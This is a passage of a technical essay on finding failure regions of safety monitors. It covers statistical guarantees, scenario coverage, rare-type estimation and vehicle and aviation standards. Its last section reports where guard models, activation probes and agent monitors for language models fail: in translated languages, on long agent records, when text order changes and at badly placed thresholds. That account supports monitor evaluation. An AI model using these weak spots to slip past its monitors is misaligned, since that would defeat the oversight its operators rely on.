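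The estimates also jump at the leaf borders. A pedestrian at 14.9 metres may fall into a leaf with a low bound and one at 15.1 metres into a leaf with a high bound, although detection hardly changes over 20 centimetres. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) compared the single tree with five smoother models on about 400,000 simulated pedestrian detections. It used the Brier score (lower is better), which is the average squared difference between the estimated error probability and the outcome (1 for an error, 0 otherwise). A random forest scored 0.119 and the single tree 0.122. The other four models, which let an input belong partly to several leaves, scored between 0.136 and 0.163.

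Gerber and colleagues also report that all five smoother models were far more overconfident than the tree, and they conclude that smoothing is a trade-off. The overconfidence figures are probably exaggerated. Calculating them means comparing each estimate with the error rate among the cases that received it. A tree gives thousands of cases the same estimate, but a smooth model gives almost every case its own, and the error rate for a single case is always 0 or 100%. The Brier score doesn't have this problem, and smoothing improved it only slightly or made it worse.

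### Why no guarantee covers every condition

A leaf's bound applies only to the average over the conditions in that leaf, and the monitor may perform much worse in some of them. Engineers might therefore want a separate guarantee for each condition, but no useful guarantee of this kind exists without further assumptions.

Two imaginary monitors illustrate the result. Monitor A misses 10% of dangers at random in every condition. Monitor B misses every danger in a finely scattered 10% of conditions and none elsewhere. If the parameters vary continuously, no condition occurs twice in the data, so nobody can tell the two monitors' results apart. A method that is valid for every possible monitor has to allow for B, whose true miss rate in any condition is either 0 or 100%. A 95% interval may be wrong in at most 5% of conditions, which is half of the 10% where B fails, so it must include 100% in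 at least the other half. Since the method can't identify the conditions where B fails, its interval must include 100% at least half of the time everywhere, for monitor A as well.

Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, calculated how wide such intervals must be, however much data is available. For a monitor with the same miss rate in every condition, a 95% interval has an average width of at least 20 percentage points if that rate is 2%, 75 points if it is 10%, and 94 points if it is 40%.

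Vovk, and later Lei and Wasserman, proved that when forecasting a quantity, such as the aircraft's distance from its limit, an interval valid in every individual condition must have infinite average length. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) studied a weaker guarantee, an error rate of at most α in every group of conditions that makes up at least a share δ of all cases. A simple way to achieve this is to keep the overall error rate below α × δ. To guarantee at most 5% errors in every group that makes up at least 10% of cases, this method needs an overall error rate of 0.5%, which requires much wider intervals. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better without assumptions.

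Their proof also relies on conditions never repeating. Each case in a very long list then has its own conditions, so the share δ of cases with the most extreme outcomes can be identified by their conditions alone. A sample drawn from this list looks almost exactly like one from the real process, so the guarantee must hold for these extreme cases too. Intervals that usually contain even the most extreme outcomes have to be wide.

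Engineers can rule out failure regions in the same simple way, by bounding the overall miss rate. If a region held at least 1% of dangerous cases and had a miss rate above 10%, the overall miss rate would exceed 0.1%. Showing that the overall rate is below 0.1% therefore rules out every such region, including those nobody thought to describe. This takes 2,995 dangerous cases, sampled in proportion to exposure, with no misses.

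The impossibility doesn't apply to conditions that recur, so engineers can still estimate the miss rate in one exact scenario by repeating it. They can also assume that the miss rate changes gradually, for example by no more than two percentage points per hour of the day, and use nearby scenarios as evidence. Monitor B violates that assumption, but the data alone can't rule B out.

### Guarantees for groups chosen in advance

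Engineers can still get useful guarantees for groups that they define before seeing the results. Suppose they list ten groups, such as cloudy afternoons and clear mornings, and the monitor catches all 100 dangers in each. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate for a single group is 3.0%. For all ten bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, each needs 99.5% confidence, which raises the bound to 5.2%. Getting back to 3.0% takes 177 dangers per group, all caught. The groups may overlap, so the list could also include all afternoons.

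For monitors that forecast a quantity, conformal prediction offers a similar guarantee. It measures the forecast's errors on calibration cases and puts an interval around each new forecast wide enough to cover, say, 95% of those errors. For new cases from the same source, the interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time on average. Calibrating each group separately extends the 95% guarantee to every group. When groups overlap, Barber and colleagues use the widest interval among the groups that contain the current condition.

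The number of groups this allows depends on how complicated their shapes can be. The VC dimension measures this complexity as the largest number of points from which the allowed shapes can pick out every possible subset. Boxes in four parameters, like those a regression tree produces, have a VC dimension of eight. Barber and colleagues showed that their method gives nearly the best intervals of its kind when the VC dimension is small compared with δn, where n is the number of calibration cases. With enough data, a guarantee is therefore feasible for every reasonably common box, but not for every conceivable set of conditions. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) explores other guarantees that fall between one for the overall average and one for each individual condition.

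In *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) found that wrappers gave the most reliable error probabilities for single predictions, while combining them with conformal prediction gave the sets of possible answers that adapted best to the conditions.

Like an overall miss rate, each of these guarantees holds only for a particular mix of conditions. For example, if a group covers all afternoons, moving flights from 13:00 to 17:00 can raise the group's miss rate above the bound.

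## What scenario coverage can and cannot show

Engineers can confirm a failure region only if they test scenarios inside it. To judge what they may have missed, they measure scenario coverage, or how much of a stated set of conditions the tested scenarios represent. The result depends heavily on which set they choose.

### Five meanings of complete coverage

An engineer who claims complete coverage could be answering any of these questions:

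| Question | Possible measure |
|---|---|
| Did we test all values of each parameter? | Share of each parameter's bands that contain a scenario |
| Did we test all combinations? | Share of combinations of bands that contain a scenario |
| Did we test all known scenario types? | Share of the listed types with at least n scenarios |
| Did we cover most of real exposure? | Share of operating time that the scenarios represent |
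| Did we vary all the parameters that matter? | None |

Full coverage by one measure implies little about coverage by another. Sharifi and colleagues drew their 1,996 taxiing scenarios as a Latin hypercube, which covers the range of each of the four parameters (time, cloud, offset and heading) almost perfectly. But if each range is divided into ten bands, at least 80% of the combinations remain untested. Testing every combination would still leave out scenario types that any pilot knows, such as another aircraft crossing ahead, because none of the parameters describes them. Engineers could add those types, but the aircraft might still spend a quarter of its time in situations that nobody listed. And even if the scenarios match 99.9% of real flights on all four parameters, those flights may differ from the scenarios in something that nobody recorded, such as scratches on the camera lens.

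The score for combinations also depends on the width of the bands. With two bands per parameter there are 16 combinations, and 1,996 scenarios will almost certainly fill them all. With 20 bands there are 160,000, and the same scenarios can fill at most 1.2% of them. *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation* concludes that nobody can test every combination for an automated vehicle, so all stakeholders need to accept a common coverage criterion. Covering arrays provide such a criterion, but only for combinations of a few listed parameters.

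Some researchers measure coverage inside the neural network instead, for example by the share of neurons that a test activates. This copies a practice from conventional software, where testers count the program statements that a test executes. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues warn in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) that such measures may be unrelated to the property under test, because a neuron, unlike a program variable, has no clear meaning.

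### The chance of missing a region

Let p be the probability that a randomly drawn scenario falls inside a particular region. The scenario falls outside with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, these probabilities multiply, so the chance that all N scenarios miss the region is

(1 − p)^N

A sample of 1,996 independent draws has at least a 95% chance of hitting any given region whose probability is 0.15% or more.

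One scenario inside the region is rarely enough to reveal a failure. If only one run in five there shows a miss, as on the cloudy afternoons of the running example, the chance of seeing no miss at all is (1 − 0.2p)^N. A regression tree needs more evidence still, because engineers often require about 20 scenarios in each leaf. These are the smallest regions that meet each standard:

| Result wanted from 1,996 independent draws | Smallest region |
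|---|---|
| At least one scenario, with 95% confidence | 0.15% |
| At least one miss, with 95% confidence | 0.75% |
| 20 scenarios on average | 1.0% |
| At least 20 scenarios, with 95% confidence | 1.4% |

A region of 1% will contain fewer than 20 scenarios almost half the time, so the region in the last line has to be larger. Smaller regions take many more runs to find. Hitting a region of 0.01% at least once with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 runs, or 69 days of simulated time at 200 seconds per run.

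The 95% also applies to one region at a time. If there are ten separate failure regions of 0.15% each, 1,996 draws miss half a region on average, and the chance of missing at least one is about 40%. Chi, Turrini and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs*, use this kind of calculation to decide how many random tests to run on models of systems such as network protocols. Each safety requirement has its own region of parameter values that violate it. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of these regions, the expected number that N tests fail to hit is

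(1 − p₁)^N + (1 − p₂)^N + …

This sum is the same whether or not the regions overlap, but overlap affects the chance of finding them all because one test can then reveal violations of several requirements. If the ten regions above coincided, the chance of missing at least one would fall from 40% to 5%.

### Sampling probability and real exposure

In all these formulas, p is the region's share of the sampling distribution, which can differ greatly from its exposure. Suppose engineers sample the time of day evenly over 12 hours and cloud cover evenly from 0 to 100%. The half-hour before sunset with less than 2.5% cloud makes up 0.1% of that distribution, and 1,996 independent draws have a 12% chance of missing it. But if a tenth of flights at a desert airport taxi in that half-hour and the sky is clear on 60% of days, the aircraft would meet these conditions on 6% of flights.

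Chi and colleagues also distinguish between a distribution that testers estimate from operational data and one that they assume. In their experiments, Chi and colleagues assume a uniform distribution.

The formula is only approximate for a Latin hypercube, because its draws are not independent. The hypercube covers a region defined by a single parameter much more reliably than independent draws do. With 1,996 bands, any interval wider than two bands (0.1% of the parameter's range) contains at least one whole band, so it always receives a scenario. For a region defined by two parameters, the advantage can be tiny. If the region spans 3.9% of each parameter's range, the hypercube misses it 4.6% of the time, compared with 5.1% for independent draws.

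For regions of some shapes, a Latin hypercube does worse than independent draws. For example, suppose a region is made up of the lower-left and upper-right quarters of a square. A Latin hypercube of two scenarios always puts them in diagonally opposite quarters, so it misses the region half the time. Two independent draws miss it a quarter of the time.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

The missed-region formula requires a value for p, but engineers can't know the size of a region they have not discovered. If they have records from real operation, they can estimate how much they have not yet seen. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a simple method for this during their wartime codebreaking work, and Good published it in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation belongs to a new type is

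(number of types seen exactly once) / (number of observations)

Suppose an aircraft records 2,000 taxi runs, and engineers sort them into types such as "another aircraft crosses ahead" or "standing water on the left". If twelve types occur only once, the estimated chance that the next run is of a new type is 12 / 2,000, or 0.6%.

This works because each run can be compared with the rest of the records as if it were new. Twelve of the 2,000 runs were each the only one of their type, so each would have surprised engineers who had seen only the other 1,999.

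The estimate has a standard error of roughly √(12 + 2 × 8) / 2,000, or 0.26 percentage points, so the true chance could be from about 0.1% to 1.1%. The unseen 0.6% probably consists of many rare types, because a single type that common would have only a 6-in-a-million chance of not appearing in 2,000 runs. The estimate does not show whether any of these types is dangerous. At worst, the monitor fails in all of them, or about 0.6% of runs.

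The method assumes that the observations are independent and come from the same conditions as future operation. Its result also depends on how finely the engineers divide the types, since narrower types are more likely to occur only once. It can't find unlisted conditions in a simulation, because every simulated scenario comes from the engineers' list.

### Collecting scenario types like coupons

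Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems*, approach the same problem by asking how much driving data is enough. They treat it as a coupon collector's problem, like estimating how many packets of football stickers someone must buy to complete the set. Their method works as follows:

1. Sort the recorded driving scenarios into types and calculate how often each occurs.
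2. Add an imaginary undiscovered type with a chosen probability, and scale down the others so that the total remains 1.
3. Draw types at random, according to these probabilities, until every type has appeared at least once.
4. Repeat this many times and find the number of draws S that is enough in 95% of the repetitions.

The engineers can stop collecting if they have recorded more than S scenarios without finding a new type. Hauer and colleagues tried this rule on four sets of types: three invented sets and a six-type city set from real driving data. The last row of this table comes from solving (1 − p)^N = 5% for the new type alone.

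| Types already known | Rarest known type | S for a new type of 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, 15 types | 2.5% | 2,991 | 29,966 | 332,544 |
| Highway, 45 types | 0.3% | 3,001 | 30,312 | 333,595 |
| City, 6 types | 0.19% | 3,063 | 29,988 | 299,330 |
| City, 30 types | 0.01% | 46,007 | 47,876 | 299,600 |
| New type alone | – | 2,994 | 29,956 | 299,572 |

When the new type is much rarer than the known ones, the simulation gives almost the same result as the simple formula, because the common types have nearly always appeared by the time the rare one does. The two highway figures in the last column are about 11% too high. This is probably an error, since the known highway types are too common to delay the collection that much. The simulation matters for the 30-type city, where half of the known types have probabilities of only 0.01% to 0.05% and so also take a long time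 to collect.

In one example, the highway set with 45 scenario types contains 50,000 recorded scenarios. Finding a new type that makes up 0.01% of traffic with 99% confidence requires 46,561 scenarios, so Hauer and colleagues conclude that there is a 99% probability that no undiscovered type is that common. More precisely, if one such type existed, it would have appeared in the data with a probability of about 99%. If there were 100 such types, together making up 1% of traffic, the chance that at least one remained unseen would be 49%.

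Very rare types can also add up. Suppose a further 1% of traffic consists of 1,000 types with a probability of 0.001% each. After 50,000 scenarios, about 607 of them would still be unseen, and together they would make up 0.6% of traffic. The Good–Turing estimate would also be 0.6%, because about 303 of the types would have occurred exactly once, and 303 / 50,000 is 0.6%. Both methods are worth using, because the coupon-collector method bounds the probability of any single missing type, while Good–Turing estimates the total probability of all missing types.

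Hauer and colleagues list several limits of their method. It assumes that scenarios are independent, and engineers have little basis for choosing the probability of the imaginary type. More data from flat country is unlikely to reveal scenarios that occur in the mountains. The method checks only whether engineers know all the types, not whether they have tested each type well enough.

### When the number of types matters

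Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, tried the method on real highway recordings. They took 14,058 three-second scenarios from highD, a collection of drone videos of German motorways, and used a neural network to group similar scenarios. They did this three times, with different numbers of categories:

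| Categories | Scenarios needed for a new type of 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

For a new type with a frequency of 0.1%, the larger catalogues require eight to nine times as much data. This is compatible with Hauer and colleagues' finding that the number of known types made no difference, although Roßberg and colleagues see a contradiction. In both studies, the amount of data required depends largely on the rarest type, and larger catalogues divide scenarios more finely, so they include rarer types. The network grouped 9,841 training scenarios, so a category with a single scenario has a frequency of about 0.01%, and collecting that category alone takes about 29,500 draws. A new type with a frequency of 0.001% is rarer than any known category, so the number of categories again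 makes no difference.

Roßberg and colleagues call their figures approximate because they ran 100,000 simulations, while their formula required trillions. They apparently set the permitted error to 0.01 scenarios. Hauer and colleagues set it to 1% of the average, and 100,000 simulations are more than enough to meet that standard.

The researchers balanced the study's data so that the car stayed in its lane in a third of the scenarios, changed lanes to the left in a third and changed lanes to the right in a third. The category frequencies therefore don't represent real traffic, where lane changes are much rarer. The network also assigns every scenario to the nearest existing category, however different it is. It would put an animal on the motorway in a category of ordinary traffic, so collecting more data could never reveal a new type of scenario. Engineers could prevent this by setting a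 maximum distance, beyond which a scenario counts as new.

### Measuring coverage in a scenario database

In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) propose four measures of coverage and apply them to the same motorway recordings. They treat each of nearly 110,000 vehicles in turn as the automated car and extract more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, such as a vehicle cutting in ahead or the car approaching a slower vehicle.

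Their tag-based measure checks whether the scenarios include the relevant parts of the ODD. The researchers attached 18 tags to the scenarios, such as "truck" or "vehicle on the rear left". For each of the 180 pairs of tag and category, let k be the number of scenarios. The coverage for a required number n is the average over all pairs of

min(n, k) / n

With n = 10, coverage was 100%. With n = 100 it was 96.6%, calculated from the published counts, although nine pairs had fewer than 100 scenarios. One of those pairs, a lane change with a vehicle behind while another vehicle moves to the right, had only 12. An average over many pairs can hide gaps, just as a monitor's average accuracy hides failure regions, so the smallest count is also worth checking.

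The other three measures check how much of the recorded data the scenario categories describe:

- **Time:** at least one of the ten categories applied about 75% of the time. In the rest, no surrounding vehicle matched any of them, or there was no other vehicle nearby.
- **Vehicles:** every vehicle within 10 metres ahead in the same lane played a main part in some scenario. Coverage dropped substantially when the researchers included neighbouring lanes or vehicles behind.
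- **Vehicles over time:** coverage was usually slightly lower again, because a vehicle could be nearby for longer than its scenario lasted.

It is easy to raise a coverage score without learning anything. De Gelder and colleagues note that adding the category "no leading vehicle" would bring time coverage to 100%, as would a category as broad as "driving on a motorway". False detections also raise the score. Many specific categories are more informative, but some will contain few scenarios, which makes a high tag-based score harder to reach.

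The Good–Turing estimate would be misleading here. It depends on how many categories have been seen only once, and the rarest of the ten has 819 scenarios, so the estimated chance of a new type is zero. But the researchers fixed the ten categories in advance, and a quarter of the recorded time fits none of them. The estimate works only if engineers also record the observations that don't fit any category.

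None of the 18 tags describes the weather or the light, so even a full tag-based score would not show whether a monitor fails in low sun. De Gelder and colleagues suggest separate sets of tags for such conditions, taken from the description of the ODD. Those tags would cover only the conditions that the description includes.

### Parameters held constant or left out

If engineers never vary a condition, no number of scenarios can show how it affects the monitor. Suppose they run every simulation with a clean camera lens. The probability that a scenario includes a dirty lens is then p = 0, so the chance that N scenarios all miss this condition is (1 − 0)^N = 1 for every N. Two monitors that perform equally well with a clean lens would produce the same test results, even if one missed every danger with a dirty lens.

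This sets a limit on what the tests can show about real operation. Let e be the miss rate in the tested conditions, and h the share of real dangerous cases that occur in untested ones. The overall miss rate can be anywhere from

(1 − h)e to (1 − h)e + h

If the monitor misses 1% of dangers with a clean lens and 5% of real dangers occur with a dirty one, its overall miss rate is between 0.95% and 5.95%. More simulations with a clean lens make the 1% estimate more precise but leave the five-point gap unchanged. Engineers can narrow the gap only by testing with a dirty lens, keeping the aircraft from taxiing with one, or justifying an assumption about how the monitor would perform with one.

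Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, describe a monitor with a large test on very few parameters. The monitored component inspects photographs of welds on car axles at a Renault plant. After a study with Renault staff, the developers chose brightness and blur as the two properties that affected it most, and wrote rules that warn when either is outside its normal range. A French testing institute, LNE, then evaluated the monitor on 11,000 images:

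| Image fault | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical motion blur | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Horizontal motion blur | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Too dark | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Too bright | 0.75 | 1.00 |

With 11,000 independent images, LNE would have a 95% chance of hitting any region that makes up 0.03% of the sample. But the results cover only blur and brightness, so they do not show how the monitor would respond to other changes, such as a new kind of steel or a camera that has shifted. The test also counted an image as dangerous if it was noticeably blurred, dark or bright, even if the component judged the weld correctly. The recall figures therefore measure how well the monitor detects these image faults, not how many of the component's wrong verdicts it catches.

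Engineers are more likely to notice a condition they failed to record if it varies in the data. The monitor then fails in some scenarios and succeeds in others that have identical recorded conditions. No rule based on those conditions can explain the difference, which can lead engineers to the cause. It is therefore useful to randomise details that seem irrelevant, such as surface textures or parked vehicles, and to save the images from each run.

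Sometimes an omitted condition changes along with a listed one, and the listed one appears in the rule instead. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes such a case in a monitored component, the network that guides a taxiing aircraft. The network's performance varied with time of day and cloud type, and it did badly at certain times under a clear sky. This surprised the researchers, because the runway was bright and clearly visible, and the network did very well at noon, when the light was brightest. They suspected that a shadow was the cause, since clouds would make it much fainter. To test this, they varied only the time of day in new cloudless scenarios and compared performance with and without shadows.

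If a shadow causes the failures, a rule such as "clear sky in the morning" works only while the shadow falls in the same place. In another season, or on a runway that points in another direction, the network could fail at a different hour. The rule would then miss the new failures and warn about harmless conditions.

Engineers who test in only one simulator also keep its physics and rendering constant. The comparisons between driving simulators showed that changing these can make a failure disappear. The taxiing study kept the weather the same throughout each run, so its results don't cover sudden changes in light.

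### Lists of overlooked conditions

One way to find missing parameters is to learn from other engineers' mistakes. Koopman and Fratrik (2019), in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events*, list conditions that they found relevant to autonomous vehicles. They wrote it because typical descriptions of an ODD are too simple. For example, the US road safety agency NHTSA names road types, geography, speed, weather and "other domain constraints". In Koopman and Fratrik's experience, the "other" conditions are numerous and hard to list without having worked on many vehicles. These are some of their examples:

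| Area | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Operating environment | Icing, glare, electromagnetic interference, blue stop signs, special traffic rules during a hurricane evacuation |
| Objects and events | Street festivals, funeral processions, farm animals, falling objects, a bouncing drink can, a passenger in distress |
| Vehicle operations | Refuelling, repairs, a car wash, a move to another region |
| Faults and limits | Insects on a sensor, a bent camera bracket, a half-filled tanker, outdated maps |

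The last row is especially important for monitors. If the monitor and the monitored component use the same camera, insects on the lens can both cause an error and prevent the warning. Kaakai and Raffi's design principles for industry include a related rule that a monitor should not share a dangerous cause of failure with the component it checks.

Koopman and Fratrik call their list "almost certainly incomplete". They also note conditions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Engineers should therefore either exclude each combination from operation or make sure the vehicle handles it safely. A large fleet will often encounter even unlikely combinations. If a combination occurs on one trip in a million and the fleet makes 100,000 trips a day, some vehicle will encounter it about every ten days.

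An incomplete list of conditions is still useful if engineers can extend it, for example with field data. The taxiing aircraft can measure its actual distance from the centreline, so its records can show every violation that occurred without a warning. Engineers can examine those runs for conditions they had not listed, add them to the simulator and check whether the misses recur. But field data takes time to collect. If a condition occurs on one flight in 1,000, engineers need about 3,000 flights for a 95% chance of recording it at least once.

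Experts can use hazard analysis to identify failure conditions before anyone encounters them. In a fault tree analysis, engineers start from an accident and work backwards to possible causes. In a failure mode and effects analysis, they start from a fault, such as a loose camera, and work out its consequences. An engineer who asks what could make both the network and its monitor wrong at once may well think of a dirty lens, even if no recorded flight had one.

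In the REAL framework, Bennaceur and colleagues also treat the grammar that defines the scenarios as something to revise whenever a failure exposes a missing condition. Their published pedestrian experiments varied only a few properties, including the pedestrian's size, clothing and direction, though their software can also generate pets and running pedestrians. They do not claim to find every failure.

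These methods still rely on people to recognise which conditions matter. Ryan and McDermid (2024) note in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up* that a formal description of the operating domain is based on human understanding, and that engineers use it to guide data collection, testing and deployment. If the description omits a condition, that condition may be missing from both the training data and the tests, so the monitor is most likely to be weak in the conditions that nobody checks. People may also overlook conditions, such as slight sensor noise, that make no difference to human vision but change a network's output.

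### What safety standards ask for

Safety standards for road vehicles treat unknown scenarios as a risk that developers must reduce and evaluate. The main one is ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality*, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022). It covers hazards that arise even though nothing is broken, such as when a camera system works as designed but fails to recognise an unusual vehicle. The standard sorts scenarios into four areas by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, then evaluate known and unknown hazardous scenarios separately. The aim is the absence of unreasonable risk, which does not require a complete list of scenarios.

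The 2022 edition is still current. A second edition that will replace it was a working draft in July 2026.

ISO (2022) also published ISO 34502, which gives more detailed guidance on scenarios for motorways and similar roads. Developers following it specify the relevant scenario space, identify its risk factors, and derive a representative set of tests from which they can argue "sufficient coverage" of that space. Its annexes discuss random testing for unknown critical scenarios and whether there is enough traffic data to set parameter ranges. The standard is also still in its first edition.

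ISO 34502 excludes weaknesses of a particular implementation, such as a learning algorithm that misclassifies an object. Developers are supposed to find those by analysing the system itself. The scenario analysis can therefore be reused for different vehicles, but good coverage under ISO 34502 is not evidence that a particular monitor works throughout the covered space. A newer standard, ISO 34505 (ISO, 2025), adds methods for evaluating test cases, using criteria such as how often a scenario occurs, how critical it is and how well the tests cover the conditions.

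Aviation has moved towards rules specific to machine learning. Rabe (2026) reports that publications by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) list 72 objectives for approving machine learning systems. The established aviation software standard, DO-178C, does not explicitly support managing training data, and Rabe finds the same gap in ISO 21448. Rabe concludes that a comprehensive approach for all industries is still missing.

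It is also unclear how much coverage is enough. De Gelder and colleagues leave thresholds for their measures to future research and expect them to depend on the context. They also see a problem with measuring coverage against the ODD, because the system has to operate safely in the conditions it actually meets, which engineers call the target operational domain. If an airport has fog on 5% of mornings and the ODD excludes fog, a test can cover the whole ODD without including those mornings. Engineers then need evidence that the aircraft will recognise the fog and stop.

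## Failure regions of monitors for language models and agents

Engineers can also look for failure regions in monitors for language models and agents. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as a search engine or a code editor. Some monitors are guard models, which are language models that label requests and answers as safe or unsafe. Others are activation probes, which read the monitored model's activations, or agent monitors, which read the record of the agent's actions so far. The search works as it does for an aircraft, but the scenario parameters are harder to choose.

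### Scenarios made of text

A scenario for a guard model might be a four-turn conversation in Swahili about maternal health, checked against a policy written in English. For an agent monitor, it might be a bug to fix in a Python project, with a file editor and a test runner as tools. The variables are topic, language, length, governing rule, task type and tools, instead of weather and speed. For an activation probe, the model whose activations it reads is another variable.

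In a flight simulator, engineers can change the cloud cover without moving the aircraft. Many parameters of text are harder to separate:

| Parameter | Can engineers vary it alone? |
|---|---|
| Governing rule | Yes, by replacing the rule and keeping the situation word for word |
| Order of the text | Yes, by putting the rule before or after the case |
| Language | Partly, because translation adds errors |
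| Length | Partly, because long conversations usually differ in content too |
| Topic | Hardly, because each topic has its own vocabulary and rules |
| Task type and tools | Hardly, because they determine which actions are possible and how long a run takes |

Even the order of the text can affect a monitor's performance. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, tested a probe meant to distinguish violations of written rules from compliant cases. Its AUC fell from 0.952 to 0.668 when the text ended with the rule instead of the case.

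When two parameters change together, evaluators can attribute a monitor's performance to the wrong one. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) rejects one collection of conversations as a main comparison because it has a built-in length confound. If harmful conversations are longer than harmless ones, for example, a monitor can score well by counting turns.

### Guard models in different languages

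Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026), in *UbuntuGuard*, separated the language of the conversation from the language of the policy. They started from questions that experts in six African countries had written. For each question, a language model wrote a policy of five to eight rules, and other models wrote one conversation that follows the policy and one that breaks it. Google Translate then put policies and conversations into African languages, ten of which remained in the final test. These are the F1 scores of six guard models:

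| Guard model | All in English | African-language conversation, English policy | Both in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| CultureGuard | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| DynaGuard | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120B | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.52 |

The larger gpt-oss-safeguard loses 14 points when the conversation is translated and another 30 when the policy is translated too. Without the middle column, an engineer might attribute the whole loss to translating the conversations. Qwen3Guard and DynaGuard, by contrast, do better when the policy is also translated. If half of the conversations break the policy, as the design intends, flagging every conversation would score 0.67. Only DynaGuard and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard clearly beat that score in the last column.

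With everything in an African language, the average error rate ranged from 24% for Swahili to 44% for Nyanja. The Nyanja figure comes from only 39 test cases, so the 95% interval for a single model would be about 28% to 60%. Abdullahi and colleagues started with 144 Nyanja cases but discarded those with poor translations, and they dropped an eleventh language, Tumbuka. The test therefore has the fewest cases in the languages where machine translation is weakest, and guard models may well be weak in the same languages. Topic made much less difference. In English, error rates ranged from 5.3% for education to 6.5% for politics and government, a gap that could be chance if each topic has a few hundred conversations.

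*BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extracted rules from AI regulations and policy documents in 13 language settings and had models write the test cases directly in each language, without translation. This removes translation errors, but the rules change along with the language, so a low score in Korean could come from the language or from the Korean rules.

Their results also differ by type of text. Each cell below gives recall, then the false alarm rate. The detailed requests add local and institutional context to the basic ones.

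| Guard model | Basic requests | Detailed requests | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 46%, 46% | 47%, 45% | 45%, 45% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 34%, 3% | 3%, 1% | 5%, 0% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 44%, 6% | 4%, 0% | 3%, 0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 94%, 27% | 72%, 0% | 44%, 0% |
| BabelGuard, 7B | 99%, 6% | 97%, 19% | 49%, 0% |

The smallest model has the steadiest recall, but it flags safe and unsafe text equally often, so it is no better than chance. The first three models never received the rules, so some of their misses may be violations that their own safety categories don't cover. Zhao and colleagues built BabelGuard and trained it on 31,000 examples from the same benchmark, but it still missed half of the unsafe answers.

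Low recall can also come from a badly placed threshold. On regulatory cases, Sadhu and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.16 for Qwen3Guard at its normal threshold, although its AUC was 0.908. Resetting the threshold with ten labelled pairs of cases raised F1 to 0.80. Engineers who find a failure region in one field should therefore check the threshold there before retraining the monitor.

### Longer conversations

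*The Oversight Gap* (2026) tests seven language models as monitors on agent records of 2 to 64 turns. When given a pair of records and the governing rule, two of the seven lost up to 39 percentage points of accuracy as the records grew longer. The other five stayed level or improved by up to 9 points. An average across monitors can be misleading here. If two monitors lose 39 points and five don't change, the average falls by 11 points, although no monitor lost that amount. The two that lost accuracy were nearly perfect on short records, so engineers could not have predicted the failure region from tests on short records.

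A monitor's performance can also depend on whether the conversations are synthetic. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* reports that Llama Guard 3 had an AUC of nearly 1 on synthetic conversations but only 0.695 on human-written ones, while Qwen3Guard stayed at 0.997.

### Crossing rules with situations

A monitor that enforces written rules should change its verdict when the rule changes. For example, a company that keeps personal data for 400 days violates a rule requiring deletion within 90 days, but a different rule may allow it. Sadhu and colleagues examined whether guard models and activation probes make this distinction.

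Their own probe averages the monitored model's activations over compliant texts (ā⁺) and over violating texts (ā⁻). The direction between the two averages is

d = (ā⁺ − ā⁻) / ‖ā⁺ − ā⁻‖

and a new text with activations a scores a · d, where a higher score means more compliant. On a public collection of cases from 20 regulatory fields, the probe's AUC was 0.952. When the researchers deleted the rule from every case, it was 0.955. Rules from the wrong field also gave 0.955. A simple model that only weighs which words occur reached 0.931 without the rule, so the benchmark hardly tests whether a monitor reads rules at all.

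The researchers first tried keeping each situation fixed and pairing it with a permissive rule and a prohibitive one. But a detector could pass that test by noticing which rule sounded stricter. They then crossed two rules with two situations. In one example, a bank may apply simplified checks to a dormant account below a certain limit, and the account in question holds $2,500:

| | Retail account | Institutional account |
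|---|---|---|
| Rule 1: limit of $1,000 for retail, $5,000 for institutional | Violation | Compliant |
| Rule 2: limit of $5,000 for retail, $1,000 for institutional | Compliant | Violation |

Each rule appears once with a violation and once without, and so does each situation, so neither predicts the answer alone. A detector has to find the type of account, look up its limit in the rule and compare the two numbers. The researchers wrote 25 such sets of four for each of eight regulatory fields, which makes 800 cases, and computed every label from the numbers. As a check, they trained the word-based model on the rules alone, the situations alone and both together, and its AUC was exactly 0.5 each time.

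| Detector | AUC | Sets with all four answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Word-based model | 0.500 | 0% |
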